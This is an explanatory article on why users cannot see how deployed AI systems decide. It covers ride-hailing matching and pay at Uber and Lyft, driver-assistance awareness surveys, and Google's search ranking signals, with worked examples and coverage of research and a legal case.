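# Explainability of deployed AI systems: why users often cannot say how ride-hailing, search and driver-assistance systems decide

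## What it means to explain a system's decision, and who needs the explanation

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out and understand how an automated system reached its decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers studied the problem in the expert systems of the 1980s. Many returned to it in the 2010s, as companies and public bodies came to rely on machine learning, which is software that learns from examples. Ride-hailing apps, search engines and driver-assistance systems are among the most familiar products that use it, and the people who depend on them usually cannot say how they work.

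The operator of such a system is the company that builds or runs it and can see its internal data. An affected person is anyone a decision is about or affects, whether or not they use the system. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out or understand how it reached a decision. Opacity is separate from reliability, which is how often a system's outputs are right, measured against a stated standard in stated conditions, so an opaque system can still be right nearly all the time.

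People want explanations even for ordinary decisions. A ride-hailing driver is offered a twenty-minute trip for $11.40, with the pickup four minutes away, and has a few seconds to accept. She wants to know why it pays less than the same trip did last night. A man searches for a bread recipe and finds a big magazine's version at the top of his results, and the owner of a small baking site wants to know why hers is on page three. A car with driver assistance brakes hard under a bridge on an empty motorway, and the driver wants to know what it reacted to.

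That car has driver assistance, a system that steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. An automated driving system drives without human supervision within set conditions. The standards body SAE International uses six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives or supervises. Level 0 provides momentary help such as emergency braking, Level 1 continuously controls either steering or speed, and Level 2 controls both together. At Level 3, the system drives within set conditions, but a person must take over on request. Level 4 needs nobody to take over within those conditions, and Level 5 can drive wherever a human could.

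### Why a trained model's numbers do not read as reasons

All three systems rely at least partly on trained models. A model is a formula that turns inputs into an output, and its parameters are the numbers inside the formula. In training, a program repeatedly runs the formula on recorded cases, compares the results with the right answers, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error.

Suppose an operator wants to predict how long trips take, and training produces this:

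minutes = 3 + 1.5 × kilometres + 0.5 × traffic lights

For a six-kilometre trip with eight lights, the model gives 3 + 9 + 4 = 16 minutes. Anyone can see that distance accounts for nine of those minutes, and that the estimate would be a minute shorter for a route with two fewer lights.

A neural network, the type of model behind most recent AI, stacks sums like this one in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple rule (for example, replacing any negative total with zero) and passes the result to many units in the next layer. A parameter in a middle layer might be 0.37. It multiplies a quantity that already mixes distance, lights, weather and time of day, and its effect on the answer depends on thousands or millions of other parameters. Training set it to 0.37 while reducing the model's errors, and no engineer chose the value for a reason that anyone could look up.

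The trip-time formula is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough that its calculation serves as the explanation. Mittelstadt gives two tests for this property in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*: whether a person can grasp all the causes of an output, and whether a well-informed person could consistently predict what the model will do. Interpretability depends as much on a model's size as on its form. If the formula had four hundred terms instead of two, a person could still read each term, but nobody could keep the whole formula in mind.

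Engineers can apply a separate method to an opaque model after it has made a decision, to produce a "post hoc", or after-the-fact, explanation. Many of these methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Mittelstadt finds it confusing to call the imitation an explanation, and treats it as a tool people can use to derive explanatory statements about the original.

Explanations also differ in scope. A general explanation ("global" in the literature) covers how a system decides across all cases, and a case explanation ("local") covers why it made one particular decision. The ride-hailing driver could read a good general explanation of how the app sets pay and still not know why tonight's offer was $11.40. A case explanation does not have to retrace every step, since naming one decisive input can be enough.

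That latitude creates a risk that an explanation will be plausible but not faithful. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. If the app displays "fewer riders nearby" next to the $11.40, but the number of riders never entered the calculation, the explanation is unfaithful, and the driver cannot tell that from her phone.

### Four sources of opacity and their remedies

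In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

Where an operator keeps its methods secret, the remedy is disclosure. Mittelstadt lists the main reasons operators have to resist: intellectual property, commercial secrets, and the danger that people will game a system once they know its rules. If a search engine published its complete ranking formula, both spammers and honest businesses could use it. Disclosure to an outside auditor bound by confidentiality addresses much of this concern, but the public must then trust the auditor.

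When users lack technical knowledge, disclosure alone does little, because few people can read code. These users need teaching and plain-language explanations. Other systems are so complex that even engineers who have full access and can read everything don't understand how they decide. In that case, the remedy is to replace the opaque model with an interpretable one or to explain its decisions after the fact.

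A fourth source is that people may not know a machine made the decision at all. People who don't know this ask for no explanation, or ask the wrong party. The remedy is to tell them plainly, when it matters, that an automated system chose the price or the order of results.

A system can be opaque for several of these reasons at once. If the owner of the baking site were given a search engine's entire source code, secrecy would no longer be an obstacle, but she would have to learn to read the code. Even then, she would find models full of numbers like 0.37 that are hard to interpret.

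### What people know about the systems they use

*I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) is the classic study of users' unawareness of algorithms, in this case the one behind Facebook's News Feed. The researchers recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, with quotas for gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and asked each of them whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five (62.5 percent) believed that it would, and did not know that an algorithm filtered their friends' posts. They thought that if they missed something, they had scrolled too fast.

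The researchers then showed each participant two columns side by side, one with every post by their friends and one with the posts Facebook had displayed. Some participants discovered that they had misjudged friendships, taking a friend's absence from the feed as a sign of distance when the filter had probably removed the posts. Awareness of the filter was related to active use of Facebook, but not to years of membership. Everyone who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, probably because Facebook shows them how many readers each post reaches.

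Many participants were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filter during the session. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and 21 had started to influence what they saw by changing settings or being choosier about what they "liked". One stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. The study is more than a decade old and covered only 40 people around one university town, so its results can't be used as national figures. It does show that people blamed the wrong person for a decision hidden from them, and that learning about the filter let them respond to it.

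People can know that a filter exists without knowing how it works. A later laboratory study, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), also interviewed 40 Facebook users and collected ten "folk theories" of how the feed chose its stories, some of them unexpected.

Most internet users say they know that algorithms tailor what they see online, but this seems to be a poor guide to whether they can read a search results page. In the *Adults Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, 85 percent of internet users said they knew about this tailoring, up from 81 percent in 2023. Only 51 percent of search engine users could identify the sponsored links on a results page, which is much easier than explaining the order of the unpaid ones. People over 65 were less likely than those aged 35 to 44 to have heard of algorithms, but more likely than 16- to 24-year-olds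 to identify the advertisements (59 percent compared with 37 percent).

In *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 American drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, and tested their knowledge with 28 true-or-false statements. Sixteen were about adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car in front, and twelve were about lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. One false statement was that adaptive cruise control provides full braking power when a frontal crash is imminent.

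The 2,267 respondents who had bought their car within five years scored an average of about 65 percent on questions about cruise control and 67 percent on questions about lane centering, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If drivers guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, a score of 65 percent would mean they knew about 30 percent of the answers (0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.65). This estimate is rough because firm but mistaken beliefs also lower scores. Among owners whose car had adaptive cruise control, 31 percent were unsure whether it worked in stop-and-go traffic.

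Drivers' ratings of their own understanding were not a good guide to what they knew. Buyers of new cars were more likely than buyers of used cars to give themselves the top rating on cruise control (44 percent versus 38 percent), but they did no better on the test. Only 12 percent of new-car buyers and 6 percent of used-car buyers recalled the seller telling them when the cruise control might not work as expected. The sample came from an online panel of paid survey-takers and under-represents older and less educated drivers, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country.

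Another result of the survey is discouraging for efforts to make these systems less opaque by teaching users about them. At the end, Mason and colleagues offered 3,582 respondents a link to a five-minute guide to the technology, but only 397 opened it and 156 looked at any of the information. People who had just seen their own test score were the least likely to click, at 6 percent, compared with 14 percent of those who got a neutral invitation. However, people finishing a paid questionnaire are a hard audience, and 92 percent of respondents said they would want to learn about these systems when buying a new car, so the timing of the information may matter more than its content.

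### Four audiences, many questions

Users need to decide when to rely on a system and what to do next. Before setting off, a motorist needs a general explanation of what the cruise control will not brake for and the conditions in which lane centering fails. Affected persons, such as the baking-site owner or the driver behind the braking car, more often need a case explanation and some idea of what would have changed the result, so that they can adapt or object. A ride-hailing driver is both a user and an affected person.

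Operators need internal detail and patterns across many cases to find and fix faults. Investigators, such as regulators, courts, crash examiners and journalists, need to check whether the operator's account is true. They depend on what Mittelstadt calls traceability, because nobody can compute an explanation afterwards if the system did not record the right data while it was running. They also have to find out who designed and tested the system, which they cannot learn from analysing the model alone.

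In the example of the car beneath the bridge, the motorist might be satisfied with the explanation "The software classified a shadow as an obstacle." An engineer would want the sensor recordings and a count of similar errors in other cars. An investigator would want proof that this explanation accurately describes how the software decided. The driver behind, who cannot see the car's messages, may need the same explanation for an insurance claim and have no way to get it.

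Knowing which audience a person belongs to gives only a first idea of what they will ask. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of typical questions from the technical literature and tested it in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the bank into a design method and matched each of its nine question types to a form of answer. The examples below apply those types to the three systems.

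| Type of question | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the app set pay? | The main factors or rules across all trips |
| Why | Why did the car brake here? | The inputs that settled this case |
| Why not | Why is my page not on the first screen? | What kept the expected result from happening |
| How to be that | What would get my page there? | The changes that would alter the result |
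| How to still be this | How much can I edit the page without losing its place? | The range within which the result holds |
| What if | What would this trip pay an hour later? | The output recalculated with one input changed |
| Performance | How often does the car brake for nothing? | Error rates and known weaknesses |
| Data | Did the training data include snow? | The sources and gaps of the training data |
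| Output | Does a high rank mean the page is accurate? | What the output covers and how to use it |

One person can ask several of these types of question in a single session. When Liao and colleagues tried the method on a hospital tool that predicts patients' risk of events such as unplanned admission, nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. One participant asked why a patient was at risk, then what care might lower the risk, and then which populations the training data covered, so she could judge when to trust her own experience over the prediction.

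In the 2020 interviews, practitioners often ranked the questions "why" and "why not" at the top, and said these questions usually followed a surprise. Answering one can leave the other unanswered. For example, a practitioner who worked on a sales-inventory tool described an explanation that attributed a poor forecast for a pair of trousers to their boot cut, and wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

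Questions about performance repeatedly ranked near the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI, which surprised Liao and colleagues. Their evidence is second-hand, since designers at one company were reporting what users ask, mostly about professional software. The designers explained that an accuracy score is hard for a layperson to interpret and doesn't help anyone decide whether to act on a particular result.

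## How ride-hailing apps match drivers and set fares and pay

A ride-hailing app makes several calculations after a passenger requests a ride and before a driver accepts it. Uber and Lyft, the two largest American ride-hailing companies, have published engineering papers on travel times and matching, but Uber has disclosed much less about prices. The table shows a simplified trip that combines parts of both companies' systems.

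| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the passenger sees | What the driver sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Pickup point, destination, type of car | A trip to price and match | The available services | Nothing |
| Travel-time prediction | Map, traffic speeds, places, time of day | Minutes to the pickup and to the destination | An estimated arrival time | Nothing yet |
| Fare quote | Place, time, predicted trip, chance of cancellation, undisclosed factors | A price | The price, before confirming | Nothing |
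| Choice of driver | All waiting requests and available drivers | At most one driver for each request | Nothing about the alternatives | Nothing about the alternatives |
| Pay offer | The same kinds of factors as the fare, in a separate calculation | A payment for the trip | Nothing | The payment and the destination |
| Acceptance | The driver's answer | A trip, or another search | The driver's name and position | Directions to the pickup |

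### Predicting the travel time

*DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) describes how Uber predicts travel times, which it uses to calculate fares, estimate pickup times and match riders with drivers. A program called a routing engine first divides the road network into short segments and estimates the time for each from current traffic. It then finds the best route and adds up the times for its segments. A person could check this sum segment by segment.

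The routing engine's time estimate is often wrong, because drivers take other routes, make mistakes or spend time looking for somewhere to stop. Uber therefore uses a neural network to predict the error and corrects the estimate by that amount. If the engine gives 14 minutes and the network predicts that this is two minutes short, the final estimate is 16 minutes. The network's inputs include the start and end points, the minute of the week, current and past traffic speeds, and whether the job is a ride or a food delivery. The network has about 141 million parameters, more than 99 percent of them in look-up tables that turn each input into a short list of learned numbers. For example, each of the 10,080 minutes in a week has its own list of eight numbers.

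An engineer can easily say that the network added two minutes to the routing engine's estimate, but not why it added that amount. In 2022 Uber retrained the network every week, so an explanation of one week's correction might not have held the next. In tests on past trips, the network's average error was about 8 percent lower than that of the routing engine alone. This gain is modest, and the system is much harder to understand, but Hu and colleagues say even smaller improvements are worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

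Uber may also want different time estimates for different purposes. A fare calculation needs the average expected time, but a waiting customer may be better served by a cautious estimate, since arriving late is worse than arriving early. Engineers can make the network's estimates more cautious by penalising it more heavily in training for predicting too short a time than too long. The time shown to the passenger can therefore differ from the time used to calculate the fare.

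### Quoting the fare

Much less is public about pricing. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists the known inputs to Uber's prices in Britain: the pickup and drop-off locations, the time of day, week and year, and the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel. Uber has not disclosed the other factors. A spokesperson quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* said the app calculates fares from real-time information about the trip, such as its duration and destination.

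Uber sets the driver's pay from the same kinds of inputs as the passenger's fare, but the two amounts vary independently, so neither person can work out the other's amount from their own.

### Choosing the driver

Lyft has described its matching in much more detail. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains that Lyft gathers all the unmatched requests and available drivers every few seconds and matches them together, instead of sending each rider the nearest driver. If it always sent the nearest driver, that driver might be far away when few were free. Drivers would then spend longer reaching their passengers and serve fewer of them, which would make free drivers scarcer still.

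Suppose two drivers are free when two riders ask for a car, with these pickup times in minutes:

| | Rider A | Rider B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Driver 2 | 4 | 9 |

If the app served rider A first and sent the nearest driver, driver 1 would go to A and driver 2 to B, and they would drive a total of 2 + 9 = 11 minutes to reach the riders. If it considered both riders together, it would send driver 1 to B and driver 2 to A, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7 minutes. Driver 1 would then get a passenger three minutes away even though another was waiting two minutes away.

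Driver 1 was sent to B because driver 2 would need nine minutes to get there. If driver 2 were only four minutes from B, the total for the first arrangement would fall to 2 + 4 = 6 minutes, and driver 1 would go to A. The assignment depends on other people's options, which driver 1 cannot see, so it could change even if driver 1's position, car and record stayed the same. A complete explanation would have to reveal where those people were. A partial one, such as "the other available driver was much farther from this passenger", would still give the true reason while revealing very little about their locations.

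Ten drivers and ten riders can pair up in more than 3.6 million ways, so Lyft needs an efficient method of searching. It gives every possible pair a weight, which is a number representing how good the match would be, and solves this problem:

maximise Σ w(i, j) × a(i, j)

Here w(i, j) is the weight for rider i and driver j, and a(i, j) is 1 if they are matched and 0 otherwise. Each rider or driver can be in at most one match. In the example, the weight could be 20 minus the pickup time. Sending driver 1 to B and driver 2 to A would then score 17 + 16 = 33, compared with 18 + 11 = 29 for the alternative.

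Lyft can pursue different goals by changing the weights. In 2021 it began setting them by reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program adjusts its actions based on the results of earlier ones. The program estimates how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 am and go on to earn $300 and $150. The value of being available there at that time is the average of the two, $225.

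The weight for a trip is the extra money that an average driver can expect from taking it:

weight = r + (1 − p) × (γ^d × V(destination) − V(here))

In this formula, r is the expected payment for the trip, p is the probability that someone cancels, and V is the value of being free at a particular place and time. The length of the trip is d, and γ is a discount factor that makes later earnings count for less.

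Suppose a driver is in a place where V is $100, with no cancellations or discounting. A trip to a quiet suburb pays $20, and V is $85 there, so its weight is 20 + 85 − 100 = 5. A trip to a busy district pays $15, and V is $98 there, so its weight is 15 + 98 − 100 = 13. The program favours the $15 trip because the driver is likely to find more work there afterwards. A driver who sees only the payment might reasonably think the $15 trip was the worse offer.

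The values change continually. After the $15 trip, the program adds the $15 payment to the $98 value of the destination. The total of $113 is $13 more than the old estimate of $100, so the program raises the estimate by a small fraction of the difference, perhaps to $100.13. When a driver sits idle, the estimate falls slightly. In Miami, the values rose on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to normal several days later. To explain a match afterwards, Lyft would need a record of the values at the time of the match and the positions of everyone in the batch.

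Lyft calculates each of these values in a fairly readable way, as a weighted sum of factors such as the zone, the time, the type of vehicle and combinations of these. Azagirre and colleagues considered neural networks, which can represent more detail, but judged them "not transparent enough" for real-time use in such a critical part of the business. Drivers gain little directly from the more interpretable model, because the factors and values stay inside the company.

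The new method seems to have worked well on average. Lyft tested it by switching the whole system back and forth between the old and new methods. It could not give each method half of the drivers, because all drivers share the same streets and riders, and better positioning of one group would affect the other. With the new method, the app failed to find a driver 13 percent less often, and riders cancelled 3 percent less often. Lyft estimated that the method would add more than $30 million a year in revenue. These are Lyft's own results, and they are averages across a market, so an individual driver could still have done worse. An early version recommended a significant number of poor matches because it overlooked some complications of the real service.

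### Offering the pay

Uber shows drivers their pay and the destination before they accept a trip. It does not show them the passenger's fare, and it bars them from asking passengers what they paid. Drivers can refuse a bad offer, but they cannot tell whether a better one is likely to follow.

Some drivers also worry that refusing jobs will count against them. In a workshop that Binns and colleagues held with 15 British drivers, one said he had turned down two jobs, got no more offers and wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" He felt pushed to accept the next job whether it suited him or not. This doesn't show that Uber penalises refusals, since drivers can't tell a penalty from a quiet spell, but the suspicion alone can change which jobs they accept.

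### From a fixed commission to dynamic pricing

Uber once used a much simpler formula to pay its drivers in Britain. The fare depended on the trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed commission, at first 20 percent and later 25 percent. Suppose the rates were £1.50 a mile and 15p a minute. A six-mile trip that took 20 minutes would cost the passenger £9 + £3 = £12. At 25 percent commission, Uber would keep £3 and the driver would get £9. Drivers could check this calculation by hand, and they earned more when passengers paid more.

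Uber first moved to fares fixed in advance from the predicted time and distance. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had probably extended the system across the UK. Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets each trip's fare and driver pay instead of applying a fixed rate for time and distance. The take rate, the share of the passenger's fare that the company keeps, now varies from trip to trip, so a driver offered £9 can't tell whether the passenger is paying £10, £12 or £18.

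After the change, drivers could no longer predict their pay from a published rate or work out the fare from a fixed commission. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports. Around the end of 2024, it began showing drivers their average take rate for the week, but an average of 25 percent could come from two trips at 25 percent or from one at 5 percent and another at 45 percent.

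Uber argues that the new system can raise pay on trips that drivers would otherwise avoid. Under a fixed rate, drivers earn the same for a journey to a busy station as for an equally long journey to a village with no return passengers. Drivers also get a firm offer before they set off. These are real advantages, but Uber could offer both and still show drivers the fare afterwards. Drivers lack that information because Uber chose not to disclose it, not because the pricing is complex.

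### What the Oxford audit found

Binns and colleagues, computer science researchers at the University of Oxford, tried to recover some of this information with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers. UK and EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Their audit used this right to collect records from 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

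Each driver's response typically contained 40 to 45 files. No identifier linked a passenger's fare to the driver's payment for the same trip, so the researchers had to match them by time. They could not calculate take rates for the year before dynamic pricing, because a field that had held the passenger's fare no longer did. Some drivers get even less data. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France until 2019, says in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that the company refused his requests for data or met them only in part.

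Binns and colleagues found that average inflation-adjusted pay, before deducting costs such as fuel and insurance, fell 14 percent, from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after it. This measure counts all the time that drivers were logged in and available, which is how a British employment tribunal defined working time in a ruling that the Supreme Court upheld in 2021. Uber prefers to count only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. By that measure, pay fell 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91.

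The gap between these two results suggests that longer waits account for most of the fall in pay. Dividing one hourly figure by the other suggests that the share of time drivers spent on jobs fell from roughly 60 percent to roughly 53 percent. Drivers at the workshop blamed the waiting on Uber's recruitment of new drivers. If they are right, much of the lost pay may have had little to do with the prices the algorithm set.

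**Uber's share.** Uber's median take rate rose from 25 to 29 percent, while the mean stayed near 25 percent. For example, five trips with take rates of −5, 20, 29, 35 and 46 percent have a mean of 25 percent and a median of 29 percent. The rate was negative on some trips because Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. On others, Uber kept more than half of the fare. Uber could therefore truthfully say that its average cut was stable, even though many drivers correctly noticed that it was often taking more.

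Averaging Uber's take rate across trips also gives every fare equal weight, whatever its value. Binns and colleagues found that Uber tended to keep a larger share of more expensive fares. If it keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average take rate is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34 percent. This helps explain why the money left to Uber after paying the driver rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. That money is not profit, because Uber has other costs. The earlier period in the comparison also includes the worst of the pandemic.

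The data covered 114 drivers continuously from a year before the change to a year after it. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 drivers earning less per hour and 21 earning more. Binns and colleagues do not say that these averages are adjusted for inflation, so they can't be compared directly with the overall averages. The drivers who gained and those who lost had earned similar amounts before the change and did not clearly differ in experience or hours worked. Those who gained accepted slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

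### Whether drivers could still predict their pay

An experienced driver can learn which trips pay well without knowing the formula. Binns and colleagues tested how far such knowledge would carry over from one year to the next by training a simple statistical model on one year's trips and using it to predict pay in another year. The model used more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They measured its success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average every time, and negative for one that does worse.

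| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.0 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

A model trained on 2022 data failed completely to predict pay in 2023, when dynamic pricing began, but one trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay well. Pay under dynamic pricing therefore followed a stable pattern, though a different one from the pattern drivers had learned.

However, models trained on data from 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 fairly well, with scores of 0.68 and 0.79, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024. This suggests that dynamic pricing did not make all the old patterns useless. The score of −54 also suggests that some predictions were wildly wrong, which can happen with a simple model when one of its variables changes in scale or meaning. The test is good evidence of disruption in 2023, but the size of the −54 score is weak evidence of how confusing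 the change was for drivers.

A simple model predicted most of the variation in 2024 pay from facts about the trip, so it should be possible to give drivers a useful general explanation of how those facts affect pay. Individual drivers can't easily build such a model, because they see only their own trips.

### How far the audit can be trusted

Passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and the way they worked all changed during the audit period, so Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. The changes in take rates are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, since a fixed commission could not have produced them. The timing is also slightly uncertain, because Worker Info Exchange International dates Uber's variable commissions in the UK to 2022 in *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*. If that is right,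 the audit's "before" year may already include some of the new system.

The sample of 258 drivers is large for a study of this kind but small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. All of those sampled had signed up with a campaigning organisation, which people with complaints are more likely to do. They were similar to other drivers in gender but somewhat younger.

Uber rejected the findings, with a spokesperson saying "We do not recognise the figures in this report" in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The spokesperson added that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up on the year before. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours, so this does not contradict the audit. Uber has records of every trip and could publish hourly pay and take rates for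 all its UK drivers, which would be much better evidence than the audit or the £1 billion total.

### The 2026 claim over personalised pay

The audit shows that pay varied between trips in a new way, but not that Uber would offer two drivers different amounts for the same trip because of what it knows about them. That allegation is central to a collective action that Worker Info Exchange International filed in September 2026 at the District Court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The claim relates to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, and follows a formal letter that the organisation sent to Uber in November 2025.

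The claimant alleges that Uber uses drivers' personal data to set a rate for each of them, and drivers fear that this pushes pay down to the least they will accept. Some say that Uber has offered the same job to different drivers at different rates. Others say that it pays less for a return journey after a long trip because it calculates that they won't want to drive home empty. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, the claimant argues that these are automated decisions that significantly affect drivers and breach EU data protection law. The claimant also challenges Uber's use of drivers' data to develop AI and its transfer of data outside the EU, and wants compensation and an order to stop the practices.

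Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations. The company said in a Guardian report, republished by the Irish Examiner, that it does not adjust a trip's price according to an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalise pay.

On an investor call about Uber's results for the end of 2023, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, spoke of targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour. That could mean choosing which jobs a driver sees while paying everyone the same for each job, which would fit Uber's denial. But Binns and colleagues report that he also described the aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", which is harder to reconcile with that denial.

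Drivers can't settle the matter by comparing offers either. Two drivers may get different offers for the same passenger because one is farther away or because the second offer came a minute later, after conditions had changed. A fair test would compare offers made at the same moment to drivers in the same position, or examine Uber's records of which data went into each offer, which no one outside the company can see without a court order.

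The claimant commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera, which estimated that dynamic pay had cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and affected Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022. These estimates are part of the claimant's case, and the court has yet to test them. The company financing the claim would receive up to 25 percent of any compensation, unless the claimant can get Uber to pay the company's fee.

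No further step in the case had been reported by early December 2026. Collective actions under this Dutch law often take several years. The law came into force in January 2020, and almost five years later the law firm Loyens & Loeff found that in many of the cases filed under it, the court had not yet begun to consider the substance of the claim.

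## How a search engine ranks pages, and what it keeps from users

Much more is publicly known about how Google ranks web pages than about how Uber sets prices, mainly because of the antitrust case the U.S. Department of Justice brought in 2020 over Google's dominance of online search. The government's exhibits include notes of interviews with two senior engineers, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*. Nayak also testified at the trial in October 2023.

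Both engineers were speaking to an expert witness, with Google's lawyers on the call, while the court was considering whether to make Google share data with competitors. That gave them a reason to stress how easily others could copy their work, but less reason to misdescribe the ranking steps. Their accounts largely match Nayak's sworn testimony. The public versions of the notes leave out some confidential details.

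### From a query to ten results

When someone types a query, Google searches an index it has built in advance from copies of web pages. For every word, the index lists the pages that contain it. If the list for "rye" contains pages 3, 8, 22 and 40, and the list for "sourdough" contains pages 8, 15, 22 and 31, then only pages 8 and 22 contain both words in the query "rye sourdough". The real lists are too long to read to the end, so Google puts the pages likely to be good near the top of each list, as Nayak explained in the *Transcript of Bench Trial* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023).

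Google may also rewrite the query. In the 2025 interview, Nayak searched for "james allan umass". The software expanded "umass" to "University of Massachusetts", recognised "James" as a first name and allowed for the spelling "Allen". A page can therefore rank well by matching words the searcher never typed.

A simple query can match ten million pages. Google's index lookup returns tens of thousands of them. Google then cuts these to several hundred using ranking signals, which are numbers that describe a web page or how well it fits a query. Neural networks adjust the scores of the remaining pages, and about ten appear as ordinary links. Programs called twiddlers can re-rank results already selected, and a system called Tangram adds other features to the results page, such as information panels.

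The small baking site's page could be dropped or ranked low at any of these steps. Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, shows the owner whether her page is in the index, but not whether it then missed the initial selection of tens of thousands of pages or reached the last few hundred and scored badly.

### What the signals measure

Google uses more than 100 raw signals and combines them into a smaller number of top-level signals. One of these, topicality, measures how relevant a page is to the query. Kim said topicality combines at least three raw signals, which Google calls ABC, for anchors, body and clicks. Anchors are links from other pages, and the body is the page's own text. The click signal reflects how long earlier searchers stayed on the page before going back to the results.

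Google also uses Navboost, a system that dates from about 2005, to count how often users clicked on each page for each query in the past 13 months. Navboost can break the counts down by location and device type. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that it is "just a big table" and not a machine-learning system, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*.

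Click counts are easy to read but can mislead, since people click on the first result partly because it is first. Nayak described an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked on it. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might get more clicks than the second without being any better, and the signal would have reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer fixed this by taking each link's position into account.

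Page quality, another top-level signal, measures how trustworthy a page is. It depends mostly on the site, so it changes little from one query to the next. One of its inputs is PageRank, which measures how far a page is from a known good source. Kim started the page quality team about 17 years before the interview, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands on each topic. A high quality score could help explain why the big magazine's bread recipe ranks above the small site's, even if both fit the query equally well.

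### Taking a score apart

Nayak said that Google computes top-level signals by taking the logarithms of raw signals, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many twos multiply together to make it, so log₂ 8 = 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Suppose one top-level signal combines a page's text, links and clicks, with these invented weights:

signal = 1 × log₂(text) + 0.5 × log₂(links) + 0.5 × log₂(clicks)

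Page A has raw signals of 8, 4 and 2, and page B has 4, 16 and 4.

| Raw signal | Page A | Page B | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 × log₂ 8 = 3 | 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 | −1 |
| Links | 0.5 × log₂ 4 = 1 | 0.5 × log₂ 16 = 2 | +1 |
| Clicks | 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 × log₂ 4 = 1 | +0.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 5 | +0.5 |

Page B wins by half a point because it scores one point lower on text, but one point higher on links and half a point higher on clicks. The other page's owner could read this as "Your text fits the query better, but the other page has stronger links and clicks." That would be a faithful case explanation, because these differences put page B ahead.

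Under the same formula, page A would tie if it doubled either its click signal from 2 to 4 or its link signal from 4 to 8, since each change would add half a point. Because of the logarithm, doubling the link signal always adds half a point, whether it rises from 4 to 8 or from 400 to 800. Raising it from 400 to 404 would add less than a hundredth of a point.

According to Nayak, Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, meaning that an increase in a signal always moves the ranking in the same direction. This makes a general explanation such as "more links help" safer to give. But such an explanation covers only the raw signals. The owner of page A could learn from it that her clicks are weaker, but not why people preferred the other page.

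### What Google's engineers can see

Google's engineers can compare results in an internal debugging window, which Nayak opened during the interview. It showed how the software had rewritten his query and listed the ten results with their scores for each top-level signal and a total called "Final IR", for information retrieval. Engineers can pick any two results and see how they differ on each signal, so they can start to explain why one page ranks first and another does not.

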